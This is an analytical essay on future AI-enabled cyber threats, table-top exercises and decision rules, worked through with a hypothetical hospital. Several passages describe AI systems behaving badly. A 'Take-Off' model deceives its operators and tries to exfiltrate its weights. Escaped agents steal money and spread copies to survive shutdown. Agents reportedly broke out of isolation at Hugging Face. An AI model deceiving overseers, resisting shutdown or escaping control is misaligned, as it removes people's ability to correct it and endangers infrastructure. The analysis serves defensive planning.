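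AI is more capable in the other three futures, but security does not always worsen as capability increases. In "Augmented Growth", dangerous incidents frighten governments and developers into serious work on safety. Allies agree on standards, and defensive AI stops most large attacks. This assumes the incidents are bad enough to change policy but not bad enough to ruin the institutions that must respond. In "Transformation Economy", two American companies supply most of the leading AI. It generally behaves as intended, but payment systems and other infrastructure adopt it so quickly that a successful attack could do more harm.

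"Take-Off" is the most severe scenario. The United States and China race to build AI that surpasses experts at almost everything, and the leading system acquires hidden goals during training. It deceives its operators, so each incident looks isolated and each repair seems to work. By the time a leaked memo suggests that the system tried to copy its weights to an outside server, it already controls critical services. The hospital's usual question of whether the defender is good enough no longer helps, because a more capable defender would be more dangerous. The scenario makes a demanding assumption, that the deception survives every test by developers, rivals and outsiders, though race pressure gives people reasons to ignore bad results.

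### National security and the theft of a model

*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop on similarly extreme scenarios, held in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, the government office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. The roughly 30 participants included intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. The five scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it and how many developers compete to build the most advanced systems. Some involve artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most or all mental tasks.

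| Scenario | What AI is like in 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Barely better than today, and easier to control | Misuse by criminals and terrorists |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced and mostly controllable, with weaknesses across society | People gradually lose their part in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Very fast, AI-driven war |
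| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Tyranny by whoever controls it |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction |

In their overview, Cass-Beggs and da Mota list stronger cyber defences as a response only to "AI Stall". For the three superintelligence scenarios, they list international cooperation. This implies that ordinary security work matters most if progress stops, which seems wrong for the years before superintelligence, when a stolen model could decide who gets there first. They consider "AI Stall" unlikely, and it is less gentle than it looks. The implications they list for it begin with rapid growth, but one of the causes they suggest is a major global cyber event.

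The theft of a model is a turning point in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, develops a model that greatly speeds up AI research. China's leaders realise how far behind they are and order their spies to steal the model's weights, and the spies succeed. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks on the Chinese developer, which has tightened its own security, and both governments become more committed to the AI race.

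The theft has this effect only if the thief has enough computing power to run the model and can use it before it becomes outdated. A small criminal gang might not meet either condition. But a developer's security can affect organisations that never use its products. The hospital, for example, could face attackers with a stolen copy of a model whose public version refuses to help them.

### Agents that run whole campaigns

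A more detailed scenario from 2026 concerns highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. These hypothetical AI systems would plan and carry out attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human supervision. Besides breaking into computers, an agent would have to set up the machines it runs on, coordinate its copies, obtain money and computing power, avoid detection and improve its methods when defenders respond.

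In the main trajectory, the United States and China could build such agents first, for tens of millions of dollars. They might decide against it if the agents were unreliable or if rivals would soon have them too. They could also use parts of an agent separately, such as a program that stays inside a network and adapts without instructions. Russia, Iran, North Korea and perhaps organised criminals could obtain agents one to three years after the first ones are built. After three to seven years, a technically skilled person with a few thousand dollars might be able to run a basic version. These intervals only illustrate how costs could fall, and the starting date is also uncertain.

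States would benefit more in some kinds of operation than in others. Spying would become easier because an agent inside a network could read large amounts of data there and send home only what mattered, avoiding the large transfers that often give intruders away. Destructive attacks would also become more practical. Past programs that wiped computers across many organisations needed a rare flaw in very common software. Agents could instead enter each organisation through smaller flaws, wait, and start deleting data everywhere at once. Blowing up a chemical plant would remain much harder, since many plants have mechanical safeguards, such as pressure relief valves, that no software can override.

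Threats would gain the least, because a government that proved it had access to a rival's power grid would show the rival what to repair, and without proof the rival might not believe it. This is a problem for a suggestion by participants in the Canadian workshop that AI powers consider rules for predictable sabotage and retaliation to prevent sudden escalation. Such rules assume that each side knows roughly what the other can do, but cyberattacks depend on hiding those capabilities.

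Whether the trajectory ends well depends on how quickly defenders adapt. Banks and intelligence agencies would probably adopt AI defences early. Regional utilities, hospitals and volunteers who maintain free software would follow later, and some already struggle with ordinary precautions. Attackers who once ignored such targets as unprofitable could afford to attack them all. In this scenario, the weakest defenders would therefore face a dangerous period even if AI eventually favours defence.

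### Accidental nuclear escalation and loss of control

Two less likely developments could overturn this trajectory. The first is an unintended nuclear crisis. Cheaper attacks lead states to intrude more often into each other's military systems, and some satellites and networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An agent sent to disrupt ordinary communications could spread into a nuclear warning system, or appear to. If tensions were already high, the victim might take this for preparation for a first strike. A Russian missile would reach the United States in about 25 minutes, so American officials would have little time to find out from Moscow what the agent was doing.

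There are good reasons to doubt that this would happen soon. Cyberattacks between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, and no government treated NotPetya, a Russian attack that caused billions of dollars of damage worldwide, as a reason for war. Old American nuclear systems also have few connections that an intruder could use. The danger depends on modernisation, which will add such connections, and on states continuing to let conventional and nuclear forces share them. The scenario would be more convincing if it named a particular system through which an agent could spread, but governments keep such details secret.

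The other surprise is a lasting loss of control over an agent. An agent might depart from its instructions because of a design error or because somebody had tampered with it. To keep running, it would then have to earn or steal enough to pay for its computing power, and place copies in several countries so that the remaining copies could rebuild after a shutdown. Early agents would probably fail and run out of resources. Even a self-supporting agent might drift from its original goal, or its developer might be able to switch it off. If none of this stopped the agents, police and cloud companies could perhaps keep them at a tolerable level, as they do with cybercriminals, without ever removing them all.

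In the scenario, escaped agents could not plausibly train a more powerful successor with current methods, because training a leading model costs roughly $100 million to $1 billion. They could make cheaper improvements, but AI companies could make the same ones, so escaped agents would be likely to pull ahead only if companies slowed their own work. This argument would be weaker if a new method let AI learn at far lower cost.

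OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face met some of these conditions, since they coordinated their attack and escaped their isolation. But OpenAI supplied their computing power, so they never had to support themselves. The incident makes the first steps towards a loss of control much more plausible, but adds little evidence about the later ones.

### How the scenarios compare

| Scenario | Speed of attackers | Trust in the defender | Concentration of providers | Relations between states |
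|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust Us | Too much for companies to handle alone | Very high, until the flaw appears | One network protects almost everyone | States secretly exploit the flaw |
| AI and Insecurity for All | Faster than investigators can follow | Low, because evidence is unreliable | Depends on who leads AI development | Arms race |
| Two Realms | Autonomous | High out of necessity | Large providers in each bloc | Two rival blocs |
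| Data Empires | Not specified | Depends on what the customer can pay | Very high | Trade continues under corporate influence |
| Slow Burn | Fast, but defenders keep up | Cautious, with limited access | Moderate | Rivalry without serious escalation |
| Open Frontier | Automated campaigns lasting weeks | Systems get wide access despite failures | Low | Severe tension |
| Take-Off | Far beyond human speed | High and misplaced | Very high | Arms race |
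| Hypercompetition | Far beyond human speed | Developers can control their systems | Two or more leading developers | Risk of very fast war |
| Theft in *AI 2027* | State spies succeed before the developer can stop them | Too high at the developer | A leading developer in each country | Retaliation and a faster race |
| Highly autonomous agents | Machine speed for weeks or months | Strong defenders adopt AI first | Falls as the tools spread | Constant intrusion, with a small risk of nuclear crisis |

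Most of these scenarios include faster attacks, less time for human decisions and rivalry between states. In many, customers also depend on a few suppliers. "Open Frontier" is an exception, but in it much of the world depends on Chinese systems instead of American companies.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the writers read each other. The passage on escaped systems in "Open Frontier" closely matches the 2026 scenario on highly autonomous agents and gives the same three causes of lost control: misalignment, sabotage and cascading failures among several agents. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite *AI 2027* among their examples of earlier work. A planner who treated each of these as separate evidence for loss of control would count some opinions twice.

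### Does AI favour attackers or defenders?

The scenarios disagree most about the offence-defence balance, which is how the cost and success of attacking compare with those of defending. Whyte expects AI to help attackers more than defenders. In the scenario on highly autonomous agents, attackers gain first and defenders may gain later. The balance varies across the British scenarios, while in "Trust Us" defenders beat criminals but lose to states.

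Part of the disagreement concerns how many mistakes each side can tolerate. Attackers can use unreliable AI earlier than defenders can, because an attacker whose agent fails at nine hospitals can still profit from the tenth, while a hospital whose defensive agent wrongly disconnects one ward in ten has a disaster. Cost also matters, since running an advanced model over all of a hospital's traffic could exceed its budget.

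Defenders have advantages too. They can examine their own software before anyone else sees it, and repairing a flaw closes it to every attacker. If developers ran tools like those in DARPA's final on their software before releasing it, attackers would have fewer flaws to find.

However, a patch protects nobody until someone installs it. Suppose researchers and attackers discover two serious flaws a month in the hospital's software. The average number of known flaws that remain open is:

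**open flaws = flaws discovered per month × months needed to patch each one**

If the hospital took 491 days (about 16 months) to install each patch, the average that the ARPA-H official gave for health care, it would have about 32 open flaws. An organisation that patched within 60 to 90 days would have 4 to 6. If AI then caused flaws to be found four times as fast, the hospital would have about 129 open flaws unless it also patched faster. To return to 32, it would have to install each patch in about four months.

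The calculation assumes that flaws keep appearing at a steady rate. If AI eventually removed most of the flaws in old software and developers stopped adding new ones, discoveries would become rare and the hospital's total would fall even if it still patched slowly. Whyte's pessimism and the optimism of "Slow Burn" could therefore both be right, at different times or for different organisations. For example, AI might help a bank that patches in days during the same year that it harms the hospital.

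"Offence outpaces defence" is therefore too broad for the hospital to plan with. Its managers would learn more by including their own patching delay in each scenario. But faster patching does nothing against an intruder who deceives the defender or logs in with a stolen password.

### Futures that few people write

Hardly any of these scenarios describes a future that goes well and uneventfully. "Slow Burn" comes closest, but even there a market falls and hostile states use AI agents to influence voters. This is partly deliberate, since the British office wanted futures that would challenge policy, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose theirs to reveal neglected risks. An uneventful future also provides too little material for a day-long discussion.

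The hospital should include a scenario in which little goes wrong. By 2030, its suppliers might deliver safer software, and its autonomous defence system might disconnect three laptops a month, nearly always correctly. Nobody would remember the last serious attack. The finance director would ask why the hospital was still paying for a night engineer, and new nurses would never have practised working on paper. This scenario tests whether the defences are worth their cost when little happens, and whether the hospital can keep skills it rarely uses. If it is left out, a plan that spends heavily on security can look good in every scenario.

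Few scenarios also consider a fault in a defence product that most organisations share. "Trust Us" comes close, but in it a state has to find and exploit the flaw. Such a fault can cause harm without an attacker, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers around the world.

Defensive software that is authorised to act could do more lasting damage. Suppose the supplier releases an update at two in the morning that causes the software to classify ordinary messages from bedside monitors as an attack. Within minutes, the software disconnects the monitors at every hospital in the region that uses it. Ambulances have nowhere to take new patients, and the supplier's engineers receive hundreds of calls at once. If staff reconnect the monitors by hand, the software disconnects them again. Each hospital needs a way to switch off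 the software without the supplier's help, and at least one person on duty who is authorised to do so.

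## Playing scenarios out in table-top exercises and war games

The hospital's managers could require in their plan that someone on duty be able to switch off the defensive software. An exercise is an inexpensive way to find out whether a tired night manager could do it.

In a table-top exercise, a facilitator leads participants through an invented crisis. They play decision-makers and describe what they would do, without touching a real network. A war game adds an opponent who also makes decisions. In a live exercise, teams defend working copies of computer systems against people who attack them. Organisers use these names loosely, so it helps to check who, if anyone, plays the attacker.

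### How an exercise works

The organisers begin with a scenario and a question, such as who may reconnect a ward. In the hospital, they might ask a night manager, an engineer, an intensive care nurse and a laboratory technician to play themselves, and an outsider to play the software's supplier. The facilitator opens by announcing that, at two in the morning, the software has disconnected twelve bedside monitors. Participants can ask questions, but they learn only what they would know at that moment. A notetaker records each decision, who made it and how long it took.

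The facilitator then moves the story forward with new information. At 2.20, the laboratory loses its connection too, and nobody answers the supplier's emergency line. The group must now stand by its earlier decisions or reverse them. After two or three turns, the participants drop their roles and discuss what they lacked and what they would do differently. Some organisers also ask them to work backwards from the crisis to find what could have prevented it.

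In a written scenario, the response can be a single sentence, such as "The night manager orders the software off." In the exercise, the night manager may reply that only the head of IT, who is on a plane, has the authority to do that.

Exercises also show how long communication takes. Suppose the nurse needs 4 minutes to report the problem, the switchboard needs 6 to reach the engineer, the engineer needs 15 to log in from home, and approval takes another 5. The hospital responds after 30 minutes, but the intruder in its scenario with rented AI tools needs less than 10 minutes.

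Participants in an exercise may disagree about the facts. An engineer may see signs of an infection while a nurse sees monitors that work perfectly and the supplier insists that its latest update was sound. People in a crisis do not know which of them is right, although the author of a written scenario usually does.

### An attack by AI agents

RAND's 1995 exercises on attacks against American computer networks had a similar structure. RAND now uses this structure for exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term that usually means AI able to do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 runs of nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 participant-hours, or about 13 people in each two-hour session.

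One of the nine concerns an attack by AI agents. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of it, which began in spring 2025. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials who advise the US president, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

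In the first turn, a cyberattack has struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people in Los Angeles are dead. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the participants learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and are taking control of factories, for reasons nobody understands.

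The four groups had 50 members in all, with very different experience.

| Exercise | Current or former principals | Current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 13 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 7 | 10 | 18 | 15 | 50 |

Only the fourth group consisted entirely of current and former officials. Nine of the twelve people in the third group were junior analysts, so their session is weaker evidence of how a president's advisers would behave.

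In the first turn, every group discussed who was responsible, especially whether China was. Participants considered a Chinese attack an act of war that would call for an assertive response, including steps to forestall Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. Participants wanted China in a broad coalition if terrorists were responsible, and needed its help quickly to lock down networks if an AI had escaped control. These responses conflicted, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

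The participants therefore looked for measures that would make sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. But they said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive and disruptive action.

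All four groups wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but then doubted whether the government could. They did not know which systems were most at risk, or how to switch off some without switching off everything. They lacked a detailed list of what to protect, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Any selective shutdown would also need the cooperation of the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad.

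In the second turn, every group wanted to strike back at the agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronic equipment. Participants in one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communication networks needed for any coordinated response. Two groups disagreed about the role of civilians. Some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment needed for recovery.

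The script explains some of these results. RAND hid the attacker's identity until the second turn, so participants unsurprisingly wanted better ways to identify attackers. The organisers also wrote the second turn in advance, so no group could find out whether its first decisions would have contained the attack. The doubts about a selective shutdown are more useful, because anyone can check them against what government agencies and companies can do.

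The timing may also have made the exercise too easy, since the participants had a confirmed culprit after a week. After the real breach of Australia's Medicare portal, OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government.

### How participants' beliefs shape the advice

Another scenario in the series shows how much depends on the participants. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which American intelligence agencies learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have already achieved AGI and asks for government support.

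Participants who worried more about falling behind China recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants also disagreed about how much time was left to act, partly because they defined AGI differently.

An organiser who invites mostly one kind of participant could get mostly one kind of advice, and a reader might mistake that advice for a lesson of the crisis. Cyber Surprise, another RAND scenario, about a Chinese lead in AI-enabled cyber capability, carries the same risk. RAND chose participants for Robot Insurgency partly from agencies that work on AI or national security, and partly on the recommendation of its own experts and of people it had already invited. This is a sensible way to find informed people, but it can bring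 together people who already share a view of the problem.

### A national champion that criminals misuse

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, used the same two-turn format for exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet in each session.

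In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so ministers who acted against the company would have to admit their own failure and damage a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competing model appears with the same abilities, few safeguards and weights that anyone can download. Ministers' influence over FlowGPT's developer does not help them against the new model.

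The officials spent time debating whether the attacks were a national crisis or an ordinary operational problem, because they had no agreed threshold. They also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they depended on a developer with an interest in playing down those risks. National agencies had no basic assessment of how exposed critical systems were, which made it hard to decide what to protect first.

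The officials also debated whether governments should share intelligence only with a small circle of trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. They found specific, practical information more useful to organisations at risk than broad warnings or silence. They also found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

These findings are probably better evidence of a government's readiness than those from Robot Insurgency, because all the participants were senior officials and because criminals already misuse AI models. The main recommendations deserve some caution, however. One is that governments should have independent experts to evaluate AI risks. This could still be right, but it supports the kind of work done by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped develop the exercise.

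The hospital can borrow the idea of a threshold immediately by deciding in advance how many monitors must be disconnected before the night manager stops waiting for the engineer.

### Exercises with technology companies

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two table-top exercises on AI security incidents with other agencies and technology companies. It used them to develop a guide to sharing information about such incidents, which it published in January 2025. The exercises are now mainly of historical interest, because AI agents have since broken into real organisations without anyone telling them to.

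In April 2026, the US Army invited 14 senior cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise called AI TTX 2.0. They came from companies including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike. In the scenario, an adversary in a future Indo-Pacific crisis uses AI to attack Army networks continuously, adapting faster than human defenders can respond. The Army asked the executives which existing AI tools could give its defenders an advantage.

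The Army held the exercise to "accelerate adoption of agentic AI for cyber defense", according to its own account in EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. It hopes to start trials of promising tools within 30 to 90 days.

An exercise with this aim can reveal obstacles to adoption, and the participants discussed old systems, incompatible networks and gaps in policy. The head of Army Cyber Command left with 19 points to consider, none of them a specific product. But the exercise is poor evidence that the Army should adopt such tools, because the organisers had already decided that it should and the companies they consulted sell them. The scenario, as the Army describes it, also didn't include an attacker who deceives the defensive AI. The hospital should likewise be careful about letting its software supplier design the exercise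 that tests the software.

### NATO's Cyber Coalition 2026

NATO's annual Cyber Coalition exercise is a more practical test. Teams defend virtual networks on a cyber range, an isolated set of computers built for practice. The 2026 exercise ran from 27 November to 4 December. About 200 organisers worked at the range in Tallinn, while most participants connected from their own countries.

Reports differ on how many people attended NATO's cyber exercise in Estonia. The Irish Times (2026) gives about 1,800. UNN's *NATO held the largest cyber exercise in the Alliance's history in Estonia* (2026) takes its figure of more than 1,800 from the Financial Times. Fakti.bg (2026) gives about 1,300, and La Nouvelle Tribune's *Guerre hybride* (2026) gives more than 2,000.

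The figure of 1,800 seems the most likely. NATO Allied Command Transformation, which leads the exercise, counted 1,300 people in 2025, so the lowest figure may be left over from the previous year. The highest may include the organisers in Tallinn as well as the teams. None of these figures measures how well the participants did.

In NATO's 2026 cyber exercise, teams defended digital versions of their own countries for the first time, instead of the imaginary ally used in earlier years. In the scenario, an unnamed enemy disrupted power, aviation and railways in Eastern Europe and the Balkans, using methods that resembled those of Russian intelligence services. LB.ua's *НАТО провів свої наймасштабніші кібернавчання* (2026) reports that the attacks on railways were meant to stop troops from moving. Participants also had to investigate an anti-drone system that the organisers had infected with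 custom malware.

Ireland's two teams had more than 90 members, including soldiers, health service staff, lawyers and 18 employees of the electricity company ESB. NATO hackers played the enemy and tried to steal classified data, cripple the power grid and interfere with satellite signals. One team lost control of its part of the virtual grid for 10 or 15 minutes, while the other kept control throughout.

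An Irish officer concluded that the country has the people to do the job. The result shows that these organisations can work together under pressure. It is weaker evidence that they could stop a real attack, since they knew when the exercise would begin and had assembled their specialists beforehand. Ranking countries by such results would also be a mistake. The director of the 2025 edition described Cyber Coalition as a collaborative drill, not a contest, according to The Watch's *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyber defense exercise* (2026).

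The exercise also left out AI. Alan Sewell, one of its lead planners, told The Irish Times that "at the moment, we don't use AI within the exercise", which the newspaper attributes to concerns about security and ethics. In the same week, a senior NATO official warned that AI could reduce the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it to hours or minutes. Cyber Coalition can therefore show whether an electricity company and an army know whom to call, but not whether they could call quickly enough during an attack that used AI.

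In June 2026, NATO held a three-day exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, that combined cyberattacks on infrastructure with AI-generated disinformation in a fictional country. The teams protected critical systems in two out of three scenarios, a narrow success according to an analysis cited by La Nouvelle Tribune.

### When the opponent can respond

In RAND's exercises, the attacker follows a script. A real intruder would notice that the hospital had disconnected the billing office and try the laboratory instead. Without an opponent who responds, participants can choose a plan that works against the first attack but fails when the attacker changes method. Autonomous defenders in simulations had the same weakness.

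Live exercises partly correct this. Locked Shields, which a NATO-affiliated research centre organises, had 16 defending teams and an attacking team in 2026. EIN Presswire's *Maryland cyber personnel strengthen collective defense during NATO Exercise Locked Shields 26* (2026) reports more than 4,000 participants from 40 nations. But an attacking team in an exercise follows rules and a timetable and has no reason to stay hidden for nine months.

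An AI system can also play the attacker. In *Red Kraken*, a war game by the American think tank CSIS, an AI agent played China in a campaign against American transport. Each side placed tokens on ten targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and freight railways, and five were weaknesses of the AI systems that increasingly run them, such as manipulated sensors and prompt injection. A side needed three more tokens than its opponent to win a target.

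The American team spread its defences across both kinds of target. The AI agent then concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for roughly three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. This is a reasonable warning against spreading defences thinly, but the rules made this result more likely. Suppose each side had 30 tokens and the defenders put three on every target. An attacker who moved second could put six on each of five targets and win all five, however well the defenders had judged the threat. The designers could replay the game with different rules to test whether the result reflects a real weakness in the ports or just the scoring.

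### Would another group decide the same?

When all four groups in Robot Insurgency want the same thing, it is tempting to conclude that nearly any group would. Suppose, however, that only half of all comparable groups would want a private channel to China for such emergencies. The chance that four groups in a row would want one is:

**½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/16, or about 6 percent**

Four unanimous runs are therefore not very surprising even if half of all groups would decide otherwise. Ten unanimous runs would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that result falls to about 0.1 percent. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND ran its exercise on AI-designed viruses ten times, with 119 participants. To show with 95 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of groups would agree, RAND would need 59 unanimous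 runs, more than the 52 runs Girven counted across all nine scenarios.

Results are even less informative when groups split. Two of the four Robot Insurgency groups chose to discuss how the public would react. By a standard statistical method, the true share of groups that would do so could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent.

These calculations are also too optimistic, because they assume that the groups are a random sample and play exactly the same game. RAND chose its participants and made small changes to the scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion. Smith and colleagues therefore defer judgements about the best policies until there are enough runs of a single scenario. They list capabilities for the government to consider, but the list reflects what participants asked for and doesn't show whether those capabilities would work.

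Results also vary with the facilitator, who decides which questions to pursue, when to move on and how much weight to give an unusual opinion. In RAND's exercises, participants also discuss courses of action that the organisers have prepared, which makes them less likely to think of a completely different one. Afterwards, RAND's analysts decide from notes which issues mattered most. Two observers could reach different conclusions from the same session, so organisers should have them work separately and then compare their results.

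War games can be run more like experiments. Between 2018 and 2020, American researchers repeated the International Crisis War Game with hundreds of players and varied whether teams could hack the enemy's nuclear command system or had a weakness in their own. Repeating a game this way can show whether changing the scenario affects decisions beyond the usual variation between groups. It still cannot show that real leaders would decide as the players did.

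AI players could make it practical to repeat a game hundreds of times. But if the same model plays every time, stable results might only show that the model behaves consistently, and people or other models might behave differently.

### Testing procedures without predicting events

Supporters can reply that much of this criticism is misplaced, because exercises are not meant to estimate probabilities. Girven describes the goal of RAND's series as preparedness rather than prediction, and the director of Cyber Coalition 2026 said the exercise is used to test existing procedures and look for gaps.

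The reply is largely right about procedures. An exercise can show the hospital that nobody on the night shift can switch off the software, even if the hospital does not know how likely a faulty update is. One run is enough, because the night shift would lack that authority whoever took part. The managers can confirm the problem the next morning by checking who has the password.

The reply is less convincing when organisers use an exercise to support a policy. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommends that policymakers continue to play out scenarios, strengthen critical infrastructure and build up the government's expertise in AI. No budget can pay to close every gap that an exercise reveals, so somebody has to judge which crises are likely or harmful enough to prepare for. Participants who have just spent two hours in a frightening scenario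 may overestimate how likely it is.

Success is also harder to interpret than failure. If the night manager cannot switch off the software in the exercise, the procedure needs work, but success shows only that one person managed it once, with colleagues in the room and no patients at risk.

The hospital could learn more from its exercise by running it twice with different night staff, the second time without warning them. One of its engineers could play the intruder and adapt the attack to the staff's decisions. The organisers should write down beforehand what would count as a failure, for example taking more than ten minutes to reconnect intensive care. In the second run, they could also leave out whoever solved the problem in the first.

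## Choosing a policy when probabilities are unknown

The managers of the hypothetical hospital can learn from an exercise that nobody on the night shift can switch off the defensive software, but not how much authority the software should have. They are considering three policies: human approval of every disconnection, bounded autonomy and full autonomy. Their grid has four futures, in which attackers are slow or fast and the defending model is sound or manipulable. If they had a trustworthy probability for each future, they could calculate each policy's expected loss and choose the policy with the smallest. Without such probabilities, they can use one of several other methods.

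### A loss table for the hospital

Suppose the managers estimate the loss from each policy in each future, in points that combine harm to patients, lost records and the cost of recovery. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Policy | Slow attackers, sound defender | Fast attackers, sound defender | Slow attackers, manipulable defender | Fast attackers, manipulable defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 20 | 100 | 25 | 110 |
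| Bounded autonomy | 15 | 40 | 35 | 70 |
| Full autonomy | 10 | 20 | 90 | 120 |

Human approval does badly against fast attackers, who encrypt the records before the engineer has logged in. Full autonomy does badly when an intruder can trick the software into disconnecting uncompromised wards. Under bounded autonomy, an intruder who tricks the software can make it disconnect only office laptops, but fast attackers may reach clinical machines while the software waits for permission to disconnect them.

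No policy is best in every future. Full autonomy has the smallest loss in both futures where the defender is sound. Where the defender can be manipulated, human approval is best if attackers are slow, and bounded autonomy is best if they are fast.

### Minimax regret

One way to compare the policies is by their regret in each future:

**regret = loss under the chosen policy − smallest loss under any policy in the same future**

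The statistician Leonard Savage developed this approach in the 1950s. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) avoided the word "regret" because it sounded emotional and suggested that people always find out what they missed. For example, managers who chose human approval might never learn that full autonomy would have saved them 80 points.

| Policy | Slow, sound | Fast, sound | Slow, manipulable | Fast, manipulable | Largest regret |
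|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval | 10 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| Bounded autonomy | 5 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Full autonomy | 0 | 0 | 65 | 50 | 65 |

Under the minimax regret rule, the managers choose bounded autonomy because its largest regret is smaller than that of any other policy. They don't need exact figures to make this choice. If attackers are fast and the defender is sound, the loss from bounded autonomy would have to rise from 40 to 85 before full autonomy became an equally good choice.

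Savage used a ladder to explain why he preferred regret to plain loss. Replacing an old ladder loses 1 point, using it gains 1 point if it is sound, and using it loses 10 if it is defective. People who only want to limit the worst possible loss will throw the ladder away, however strongly tests suggest that it is sound. People who want to limit their regret have a reason to use the tests. Discarding a sound ladder has a regret of 2 and using a defective one has a regret of 9, so a good test lowers the largest expected regret.

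The rule also allows the managers to choose by lot. If they drew lots with 2 chances in 15 of full autonomy and 13 in 15 of bounded autonomy, their largest expected regret would fall from 20 to about 17. Savage considered such mixtures legitimate and compared them to the random samples statisticians draw. But a hospital would struggle to justify a lottery to the family of a patient in a closed ward.

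Savage did not regard the rule as a general guide to good decisions. In one example, somebody offers to bet at even odds that American cars will have stopped using internal combustion engines by 1970. Savage expected his readers to consider it very sound to bet against this, but the rule leads to tossing a coin over whether to accept. He found the rule acceptable when the largest regret it leaves is small compared with the losses that other serious options could bring. The hospital roughly meets this condition, since 20 is less than a third of 65 and a quarter of 80.

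Savage also adapted the rule to groups that must act together but disagree about the facts, such as juries. Suppose the hospital's head of security is certain that attackers are fast and the defender is sound, while the head nurse is certain that attackers are slow and the defender is manipulable. The head of security would expect a regret of 80 from human approval, and the head nurse would expect a regret of 65 from full autonomy. With bounded autonomy, they would expect regrets of only 20 and 10, respectively. Savage called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because an opinion counts equally whether one person or twenty people hold it, and he warned that members might lie about their beliefs to influence the result. Counting opinions equally could help the hospital, however, because a lone warning from a night nurse would still count.

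Minimax regret is suitable when planners are choosing among a few policies across a few possible futures, can estimate the losses, and can accept the largest regret that remains.

### A limit on acceptable losses

If the managers care less about regret than about keeping the hospital open, they can set a limit on losses and look for a policy that stays within it in every future. This resembles what the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". Suppose the hospital can absorb a loss of 75 points. Only bounded autonomy stays within this limit in all four futures. Human approval exceeds it whenever attackers are fast, and full autonomy exceeds it whenever the defender can be manipulated.

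For any limit from 70 to just under 110, bounded autonomy is the only policy that passes in every future, so the managers don't need to set the limit precisely. Below 70, no policy does, and they would have to find a new one.

The managers had planned to retest a successful policy assuming that neighbouring hospitals' defences are fully autonomous. When attackers are fast and the defender is manipulable, the loss under bounded autonomy is only 5 points below the limit. If the neighbours' defences closed their wards on the same night and this hospital could not transfer patients, the extra loss could easily exceed 5 points. The managers therefore need a transfer agreement with a hospital that uses different software, or enough spare beds to do without one.

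### Robust decision making

The table has only four futures, but attackers may need anywhere from ten minutes to ten days, and they may fool the software as often as once in two attempts or as rarely as once in a thousand. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) describe robust decision making, which uses a computer to compare policies across hundreds to millions of futures. They developed it at RAND for policies with consequences decades ahead.

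The planners first sort what they know into the actions they can take, the uncertainties outside their control, the measures of success, and the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results. The hospital's actions would include the three policies, and its uncertainties would include the speed of attackers. The head nurse might measure success by hours of interrupted care, and the finance director by cost. A policy should do reasonably well on both measures, so the nurse and the director don't have to agree on a single score first.

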